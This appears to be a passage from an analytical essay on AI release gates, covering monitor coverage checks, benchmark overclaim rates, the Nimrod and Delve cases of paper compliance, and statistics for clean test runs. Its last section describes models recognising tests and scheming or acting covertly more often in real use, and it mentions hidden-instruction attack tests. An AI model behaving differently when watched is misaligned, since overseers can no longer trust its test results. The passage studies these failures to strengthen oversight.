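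Logs with different gaps can also get the same score. The coding log and a log from a web research agent both scored 0.458, but the coding log lacked information identifying a grader or monitor, while the research log had that information but an incomplete record of messages and events. A real log from Inspect, a testing framework made by the UK AI Security Institute, scored 0.667, the same as the instrumented billing log, even though it lacked some of the information needed to identify its model. Solozobov's original design addresses this by rating each claim according to the weakest property it depends on, so plentiful evidence about one property can't make up for having none about another. The released tool uses an average instead. Until that changes, anyone who uses the tool at a gate should look at the list of gaps before the score.

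A release note can prevent much of the confusion by reporting evidence and behaviour separately. In the billing agent's note, the team would state that it had completed F03 and F07 but had run no new tests of behaviour, and that the known error rate was unchanged. A manager could still approve the release, but would know that the agent was the same one the gate had blocked.

### Checking that the monitor did its job

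A gate can require more than a monitor's name. Solozobov's tool also checks whether the monitor scored every risky step. The demonstration uses two logs from an invented payments agent, both naming the same monitor. The monitor scored all three risky steps in the first log but only one in the second, where it missed a money transfer and a record deletion. The rule about F07 would accept both logs, but the coverage check blocks the second.

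This is a better criterion because meeting it honestly requires running the monitor on the steps that matter, rather than just adding a name to the log. But a monitor that gave every step a suspicion score of zero would still have full coverage, so the check shows only that the monitor ran.

The team also decides which steps count as risky. By default, every step in which the agent uses a tool counts. Coverage in the worse log is 33% under that default, but it falls to zero if the team lists only the transfer and the deletion, and rises to 100% if the team lists only the step that the monitor scored. The gate's owner should set the list before the run and shouldn't let the team change it afterwards.

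*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a different way to stop good records from making up for bad behaviour. A deployment would get a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions, including risk, control and auditability, and would need to reach the threshold on all of them. If every threshold were 70, a system with 95 for auditability and 50 for risk would stay blocked however much logging its developers added. The rule is sound as long as the risk score comes from tests of what the system does.

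Saparning argues less convincingly that a preliminary check of the evidence prevents paper compliance. The check confirms that the required documents exist, have correct digital fingerprints, and are consistent with one another. A log from a monitor that never raises an alarm could meet all three conditions.

### How often a record is mistaken for an answer

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often the container fallacy occurs in simple checks. It has 64 invented cases, each about one decision by an agent. The cases cover eight kinds of record, such as reasoning logs, signed chains of delegation and the logs of a firewall that screens tool calls. Each kind has one complete case and seven damaged ones. Some damaged cases lack the policy behind the decision or the evidence of who authorised it. In others, the records disagree about who acted, or only the final action remains.

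A check "overclaims" when it accepts the evidence as sufficient although something necessary is missing or contradictory. Solozobov tried five checks. One looks only for a trace (a record of the agent's steps), one for a record that fits an agreed schema, and one for an entry in a ledger such as a signed audit log. A stricter checklist requires four types of document together, and the strictest check applies a validator written for the particular kind of record. The last row of the table shows a check that accepts everything, for comparison.

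| Check | Cases accepted, out of 64 | Accepted wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record fits a schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| All four types of document exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A validator for that kind of record passes | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Accept everything | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |

The 75% figure is easy to misuse because it depends on the mix of cases. Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so a check that accepted everything would overclaim on 87.5% of them. The rate would be lower in a collection with more complete records. The share of insufficient cases that each check accepted is more informative. The check for a trace accepted 48 of the 56, or 86%, and the check for a ledger entry accepted 57%. These figures describe how the checks respond to damage that Solozobov designed, not how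 often real logs have such gaps.

All three simple checks failed on every case where the policy or authorisation was missing, or where the records conflicted about who acted. This pattern is more useful to a gate designer than the overall rates. When an agent moves money, the trace of the transfer can look perfect even though the evidence that anyone approved it is missing. A gate for such an agent should specifically require evidence of the approval rather than just "a trace of the run".

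The two stricter checks accepted all eight complete cases and rejected all 56 damaged ones, which complicates the argument against checking for documents. Solozobov warns that a full set of documents can still lack the policy or authority behind a decision, but the benchmark can't measure how often that happens because none of its cases combines a full set with such a gap. Solozobov's own scorer, which examines eight properties of each decision, also got every overall verdict right, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It detected insufficient evidence without reliably identifying what was wrong with it.

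### When better evidence raises the level

*AgentStripes* (October 2026) is a more ambitious attempt to separate the quality of a safeguard from the quality of the evidence for it. It rates 40 agent capabilities on a scale from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). These include asking for approval before consequential actions and stopping a run that would otherwise go on forever. A separate grade records the kind of evidence behind each rating, from documentation (lowest), through code and the developer's own test runs, to independent testing (highest).

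Reports show the two grades separately, but the overall score multiplies them. Each grade of evidence has a credit, such as 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code or 0.85 for the developer's runs. A capability earns its rating divided by three, times the credit for its evidence. An adequate safeguard, rated 2, earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47 if a reviewer finds it in the code. If the developer then demonstrates it in test runs, it earns 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.57. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than the adequate one found in the code.

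To reach a given level, from zero to seven stripes, an agent must also pass gates that the score can't override. *AgentStripes* describes a planned rule that documentation alone cannot pass a gate, except for the requirement to document the agent's purpose. For example, written instructions would no longer be enough to show that other people can run an agent; someone would have to start it in a test environment.

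The version they tested on 30 public repositories had no such rule. Of the 22 releases that passed the gate for basic requirements, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. Often that requirement was the agent's purpose, for which documentation is the natural evidence, but for ten releases it was the claim that other people could run the agent. Applying the planned rule to the stored ratings would lower the level of 12 of the 30 releases.

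Above two stripes, *AgentStripes* requires evidence from runs and begins to include criteria for the agent's behaviour. To show that an agent keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions, testers must hide malicious instructions in the material it reads, using at least twenty attacks the developer hasn't seen and repeating each at least five times. The agent fails if a hidden instruction triggers a consequential action even once. A developer whose agent obeys such instructions can't pass by describing the agent better. The study didn't test this part of the model because the assessors worked only from code and documentation, which limited every release to two stripes.

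They did find a weakness in what the judges saw. Three AI judges rated each release from a dossier of at most 90,000 characters, which often left out most of the files. When a new panel judged the same dossiers, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the dossiers changed too, which is no better than chance given how often each level occurred. The change of judges doesn't explain the difference, because all eight levels matched in a further comparison of eight repositories with new judges and identical dossiers. But all the judges came from one family of models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes.

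The individual ratings stayed fairly stable when the dossier changed, but the levels did not, because a gate can depend on one capability and the judges sometimes couldn't rate that capability without a file they hadn't received. This affected 22 gate ratings in 15 repositories, and in every case the release contained the missing material. Nine releases earned no stripe, but the judges hadn't found any of them to lack a basic capability. Their true level was undetermined, and *AgentStripes* reported the lowest level the evidence allowed.

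A developer could therefore raise an agent's level at a gate by changing which files the judges see, without changing the code. Anyone comparing two versions of an agent should first decide how to select files, then give the judges the same kinds of evidence for both.

*AgentStripes* defends letting levels rise with evidence by treating a level as a lower bound on how well the agent is built, given what the assessors could see. Older methods of assessing software processes similarly give credit only for practices that an assessor can confirm. A safeguard that nobody can find or check earns no credit, and the level can rise once someone demonstrates it. To avoid punishing developers for a poor assessment, the model reports a range whenever the judges couldn't check a requirement.

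This is a good defence of the levels for the uses their developers intend, such as planning improvements or sorting agents for closer review. It would be a poor defence of a release decision, and the developers list accepting an agent for deployment among the uses that no evidence yet supports. They also expect some agent developers to optimise for the level, for instance by adding an approval step that approves everything by default. A gate owner who wants to use the levels anyway should ask for the ratings and the evidence grades behind them. If an agent has moved from one stripe to two only because the evidence grades have risen, the reviewers know more about the agent, but the change in level doesn't show that it has become safer.

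## Recognising paper compliance in a safety file

Real safety files are much longer than Solozobov's billing logs, and the people who approve them usually know less about the system than the people who wrote them. Approvers therefore need ways to recognise paper compliance, which means meeting a requirement in the documents without having the control or doing the analysis they describe. Two cases suggest how to recognise it. One is the loss of a British military aircraft, which an official inquiry examined for two years. The other is a set of allegations against Delve, a software company, which denies them.

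### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, its crew had a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. They carried out their drills and turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, recounted the accident in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

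The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the fire to design decisions made decades earlier. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the manufacturers installed a hot-air duct around 1969, an extra air-conditioning unit around 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had broken. An inspector looking for faulty parts could have missed the danger, because it came from putting working parts too close together.

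From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, to identify and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards like this one before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005, and BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Larger sums also circulate, perhaps because consultants charged more than £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

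BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. The review found that BAE gave its customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the job was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

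Parts of the analysis also described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several of the errors.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
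| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of this table. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave.

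The project team signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them, and had not properly briefed the person it sent to the critical handover meeting. Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Two of the three organisations that had apparently checked the file had mostly trusted the first.

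#### "Safe anyway"

The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. It also found that careless work seemed harmless to the people involved because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. They assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and that they were only documenting what everybody knew.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe settled the conclusion before the analysis began. It made an open hazard look like unfinished paperwork and an estimate of one leak in a million hours seem plausible. The people preparing the safety case searched old design records for proof of safety instead of looking for gaps in that proof. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review calls the rupture a missed "wake up call" because nobody worked out what it meant for the rest of the fleet or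 for the safety case.

Thirty years of flying was evidence that the RAF's Nimrods were safe, but it was weaker than it looked because the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated a year of safe use as a chatbot as proof that the same model could safely run code on customers' computers.

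#### What a reviewer could have noticed

A reviewer in 2005 could have found problems with the safety case without predicting the fire. Counting the open hazards would have shown that the analysis was unfinished, and asking an engineer at Kinloss about a few of its claims would have shown that some were false. The reviewer could also have asked to see the complete safety case, which, according to the Military Aviation Authority, was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

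The review concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, though somebody would also have had to act on its findings while the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel remains uncertain, but the review concludes with certainty that the duct ignited it, and the safety case was wrong about the duct wherever the fuel came from.

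### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

For many software companies, this report works like a release gate. Large customers ask for it before they buy, and Corporate Compliance Insights notes that they tend to look no further once they have it. Delve sold software that promised to help companies get through the process. It had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation and was backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

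In December 2025, Delve's clients received an anonymous email with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports. The following March, a group of anonymous former customers calling itself DeepDelver published *Delve*, an investigation based on the leak. It alleged that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened, and that Delve in effect acted as the auditor while its reports claimed independent verification.

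IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes claims that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used nearly identical standard wording. Audit conclusions were allegedly written before the periods they covered had ended, and reports allegedly marked controls as effective although evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response was missing. Critics also alleged that none of the 259 Type II reports recorded a security incident.

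Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak within days but assured clients that it did not affect the validity of their audit reports. Delve has since left Y Combinator, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance vendor. An accelerator can part with a company for many reasons, so the departure does not show whether the audits were sound. The claims of fabrication remain allegations unless a court or a professional body upholds them.

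#### How much the similarities prove

Some repetition between SOC 2 reports is normal, so the figure of 493 out of 494 may be less damning than it sounds. The reports restate the same criteria, and many young companies use the same cloud provider, code host and payroll service. Two honest reports by one auditor could therefore share most of their text.

The parts that describe a particular company are more revealing. The forum post *We indexed the Delve audit leak*, by fadijob, reported that the main sections started on the same pages in every Type II report in the leak, with the tests always on page 59. If auditors had described each company in as much detail as it needed, the later sections should have started further back in reports on complicated businesses. The post also claimed that the descriptions came from the companies' marketing websites. It found the same auditor's licence number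 in 487 reports, but this is weaker evidence because it might show only that one firm did most of the work.

The timing matters most, because no auditor can honestly conclude in March that a control worked from January to June. The leaked files may still have an innocent explanation, since Captain Compliance describes them as drafts, and a draft may contain a placeholder such as "no exceptions noted" that the auditor is supposed to replace if a test fails. A reviewer could settle the question by comparing drafts with final reports. The template was only a convenience if auditors sometimes changed the conclusion after seeing the evidence, but if they never did across hundreds of clients, they probably weren't using the evidence to reach it.

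### Five signs and how to check them

The two cases suggest five signs of paper compliance that a reviewer can look for without special access to the system. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, so the table pairs it with a question that should help the reviewer tell which applies.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions dated before the evidence | The team started from a template | The version history, and an example of a conclusion that changed |
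| Text shared with files for other systems | The systems share a standard or components | The passages that apply only to this system |
| No adverse finding anywhere | The system is simple, or the team fixed the problems earlier | The raw test results and the list of fixed problems |
| Hazards closed by reference to other documents | The details really are in those documents | The control or test at the end of the chain |
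| No design change traceable to the analysis | The design was already mature | One decision that the analysis changed or confirmed |

Dates are easy to check when a team keeps its documents in a version-control system. Suppose someone added the sentence "safeguards are adequate" to a coding agent's release file on 3 May, but the attack tests ran from 10 to 20 May. The reviewer should ask what test result would have made the author delete the sentence. A team that agreed beforehand on what would count as a failing result can answer at once.

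In warnings summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, said organisations should be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because the writers may be forcing new problems into an old structure. A reviewer can check an AI developer's file for this by removing everything that also appears in the file for its previous model. If only the name and the scores are left, even though the new model can use tools that the old one couldn't, the team probably hasn't analysed those tools.

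*The absence of adverse findings* means little in one file and much more in a large collection. Suppose each company independently had a 5% chance of an incident that belonged in its report. The probability that 259 honest reports would contain none is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. If the chance were only 1%, the probability would be about 7%, which is unusual but proves little. A reviewer therefore needs a rough idea of how often problems occur before treating a clean record as suspicious. For an AI developer, the reviewer might look at all its release files from the past two years.

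*Closing hazards by reference* can make a weak argument look complete. In Kelly's example diagram, only a pointer to the hazard log supports the claim that the team has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards. The reviewer should pick a serious hazard and follow the references until they reach a control that acts on the system, such as a permission that blocks a command, or a test of that control. In the Nimrod's case, following hazard H73 would have led to an open entry, and later to a "Tolerable" rating based on an unrealistic assessment.

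Design changes are the best evidence that somebody used the safety analysis. The Military Aviation Authority's manual points out that a safety case doesn't reduce risk until people act on its findings. Kelly describes the "apologetic" safety case, which a team writes after finishing the design, when any problems it finds would be too expensive to fix. The team then explains why each defect is acceptable. If an agent's developers can't name a permission, prompt or safeguard that changed because of their risk analysis, they may have written it too late.

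These signs show that the file may be poor evidence, not that the system is dangerous, so the reviewer should ask for better evidence before relying on it. Teams will also learn what reviewers look for. A team that knows reviewers distrust spotless files can include a trivial defect and a trivial fix, and software can easily reword a copied paragraph. The check that would have worked best on the Nimrod is harder to cheat. The reviewer picks a few factual claims at random, without warning, and compares them with the system. For example, if an agent's file says that outgoing network connections are blocked, an engineer can try to open one.

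### What failed cases can't show

People know about the Nimrod safety case because an aircraft exploded, and about Delve's reports because somebody leaked them. Cases that come to light this way can show how paper compliance happens, but not how common it is. They also can't show how many accidents careful safety cases have prevented, because prevented accidents don't lead to inquiries.

They also don't show how reliable the five signs are. To find out, somebody would have to check for the same signs in the files of systems that turned out to be safe. Many safe aircraft may have had long, copied and largely unread safety cases. If so, a reviewer who rejected every such file would delay many good systems for each bad one caught.

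Haddon-Cave's team also had the benefit of hindsight. It knew which part of the aircraft had burned, so it knew to look up H73. A reviewer in 2005 would have seen H73 among many other hazards. The number of open hazards is therefore a fairer lesson than the error about the duct, because anyone could have counted them without knowing what would happen.

### The dispute over whether safety cases work

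Some engineers conclude from cases like the Nimrod that regulators should not rely on safety cases at all. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. This definition matters to the criticism because people arguing for a conclusion tend to notice the evidence that supports it.

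Leveson summarised the objections in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Confirmation bias affects reviewers as well as authors, so a review doesn't necessarily correct it. Regulators would also need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a different argument for each system. Leveson expects prescriptive rules based on past experience to work better. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little of it making the system safe, and cites the Nimrod as an example.

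Peter Wilkinson helped to build the safety-case system that Leveson criticises. He worked on Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and he later led the design of Australia's offshore regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objects most strongly to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He points out that she gives no source, and argues that the published North Sea figures don't support her.

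Wilkinson is right that the claim needed a source, but his own evidence can't settle the matter. His figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they can't be used to compare the industry before and after. He also thinks Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a seriously flawed version of the method. This is a reasonable complaint about one example, though defenders of any method can call its failures bad versions of it.

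His answer to confirmation bias is more useful. He argues that Leveson neglects how much British and Australian offshore regulators emphasise challenging the documents they receive. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it did not read BAE's reports. On this reading, Nimrod shows that a safety case is worth little without a serious challenger, a narrower conclusion than Leveson's.

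Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's rules improved the way companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and a manager can sincerely believe an exercise was valuable even if it prevented no accidents.

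The two sides agree that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are too rare to provide much data, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else a company does. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson warns that they don't track the risk of a disaster. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the belief that teams only ever write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that the same questions about effectiveness and cost apply to every safety activity, and that nobody has answered them for most activities. The prescriptive rules that Leveson prefers therefore need evidence that they work, too.

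Haddon-Cave, whose inquiry gave the critics their favourite example, wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when used properly. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, public statement, December 2009).

Wilkinson argues that prescriptive rules suit a fleet of similar machines under one operator, such as American nuclear submarines, better than a varied industry whose technology changes quickly. AI is closer to the varied industry, and there is little history on which to base detailed rules. But Leveson's worry about expertise is also greater for AI, because few people outside the leading companies can judge an argument about a new model.

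A gate can combine fixed limits with a safety case. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended using both approaches, and Britain did. An AI developer could set fixed limits for harms that it already knows how to test, such as deleting a user's files, and require a safety case for the rest. It should then give somebody the time, access and authority to challenge that case. Renaming the document a "Risk Case", as Haddon-Cave suggested, would help the challenger because its writers would have to begin with how the system could hurt people.

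## Calculating how much new evidence should change the decision

A challenger who finds that a safety file is genuine still has to decide how much it should count. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a record if the system is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means safe and unsafe systems produce the record equally often, so finding it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

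Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that an agent is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. The agent's log names its monitor, and the reviewer believes that 90% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe ones have such logs. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies the odds by this ratio and gets 12 to 1, or about 92% confidence (12/13).

A real reviewer would have to estimate both percentages and could easily get them wrong. In *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for building safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace this method of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, but they mostly advise against assigning numbers. They think rough labels such as "low" and "high" provide most of the benefit, because reviewers still have to ask whether the evidence fits the opposite claim equally well.

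*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that whether 92% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe agent would be a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the odds that the agent is safe should be at least 100 to 1, or about 99%, before release. A reviewer who starts from 4 to 1 therefore needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 25. The monitor's name has a ratio of only 3, so the release should wait.

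### When every release has the record

A likelihood ratio of 3 might be about right while teams decide for themselves whether to name the monitor. The ratio will shrink once a gate requires the name, as the causal variant of Goodhart's law predicts. If 98% of safe agents and 95% of unsafe ones then have a named monitor, the ratio falls to 1.03, and a reviewer who sees the same log entry should put the probability that the agent is safe at about 80.5%.

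| | Safe agents with the record | Unsafe agents with the record | Confidence if the record is present | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate requires it | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| After the gate requires it | 98% | 95% | 80.5% | 62% |

Economists study this problem in signalling theory. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains why employers would pay more for a qualification that taught workers nothing useful. It can still identify able workers if they find it easier to get than others do. If everyone finds it equally hard to get, everyone or no one will get it, and employers learn nothing. Adding a log field takes an afternoon whether or not the agent is safe, but passing a serious attack test takes more work if the agent is unsafe, because its developers have to fix the weaknesses as well as pay for the test.

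The gate's owner may still have good reason to require the monitor's name because, as the last column shows, its absence should lower the reviewer's confidence even after nearly everyone supplies it. But the owner should give no credit for supplying it.

### When an unchanged system should pass

More evidence can also justify releasing a system that nobody has changed. Suppose a gate allows a coding agent to delete a user's files without permission in at most 0.5% of tasks, and requires 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, it will get through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

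*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 598 | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If a gate requires 95% confidence that an agent fails in less than 0.5% of tasks, it should hold back an agent that has completed only 100 trials without a failure, because the true failure rate could still be 3%. After 598 trials without a failure, the same agent should pass. Both decisions are right because the second is based on more evidence. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many agents. If a hundred agents each had a true failure rate of exactly 0.5%, about five would pass by luck.

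The extra trials deserve credit because any of them could have gone wrong. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would have about one chance in 80 million of completing 598 trials without a failure. Naming the monitor doesn't deserve the same credit, because that agent could do it as easily as a safer one.

The same number of clean trials provides much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. This result has a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favor of a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, enough to raise a reviewer's confidence in the lower rate from 80% to 98%. For a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, the ratio is about 1.3, which raises confidence from 80% to only 84%. Testers would need almost 300,000 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% when the harm occurs once in 100,000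 prompts.

A failed attack by skilled testers can be stronger evidence of safety than thousands of clean results from a fixed set of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team of testers has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one, so one failed campaign gives a ratio of 9 in favour of safety (0.9 / 0.1). A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that ratio when testing for a harm rate of 0.1% against 0.05%. But if the team would also break 90% of safe models, its failure to break this one is no evidence either way. A developer who reports only its testers' success rate against unsafe models therefore leaves out a number needed to calculate the ratio. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the testers base each prompt on the replies to earlier ones.

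### How AI tests break the assumptions

The calculation for the coding agent assumes that the trials are independent, that they reflect how people will use the agent, and that the team fixed the number of trials in advance. AI tests often break all three assumptions.

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 598 trials would count as about 176 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.5% to about 1.7%. The correction is approximate, but it shows how a team could meet a required number of trials by rewording old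 prompts.

Even the number of trials can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Kaur points out that the card didn't report how many responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users.

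*Testing until the result looks good* breaks another assumption. Suppose a team plans 598 trials and one of them fails. A design that allowed one failure from the start would need 947 trials, so the team runs another 349 without a failure and submits the total. If every team did this, an agent whose failure rate is at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Discarding the failed batch and starting again is worse, because such an agent has about a 40% chance of at least one clean batch in ten attempts. Bloomfield and Rushby also object to the claim "Passed N tests" because almost any system would eventually pass N tests if nobody counted its failures.

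*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Developers can check the bound after every run and stop when they like. The classic estimate of that chance (Good, 1953) is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If six kinds had each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimate would be 0.6%. On records of real coding sessions, the new method gave tighter bounds than simple ones based on Good's estimate, including one that is valid only if developers choose the number of runs in advance.

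This bound falls as testers discover more failures, even if nobody fixes any of them. A developer could satisfy a limit on unknown failures while the agent kept deleting files in a way everyone knew about. The gate therefore needs a separate limit on known failures.

A trial can also differ from an attempt in real use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that might complete a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps the steps it has already completed. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at each step in use than it was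 from the testers' prepared starting points, which the tests can't confirm.

A clean result on unusual prompts also doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary ones. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference matters less for a test of deliberate misuse, since attackers don't write ordinary queries either. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

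The system may also change after the test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many products depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. After such a change, a developer can't simply add new clean trials to the old total, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Models that recognise tests

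A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how reliably it rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't establish that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

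The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was sensible, because nobody could say how much weight a good result deserved.

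Running more trials doesn't help when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of real uses, with a gate that allows up to 10%. Ten thousand tests would measure the 5% very precisely, and the model would still pass. A score averaged over test-like and realistic settings doesn't show the gap either, so testers have to run the same tasks in both kinds of setting and compare the results.

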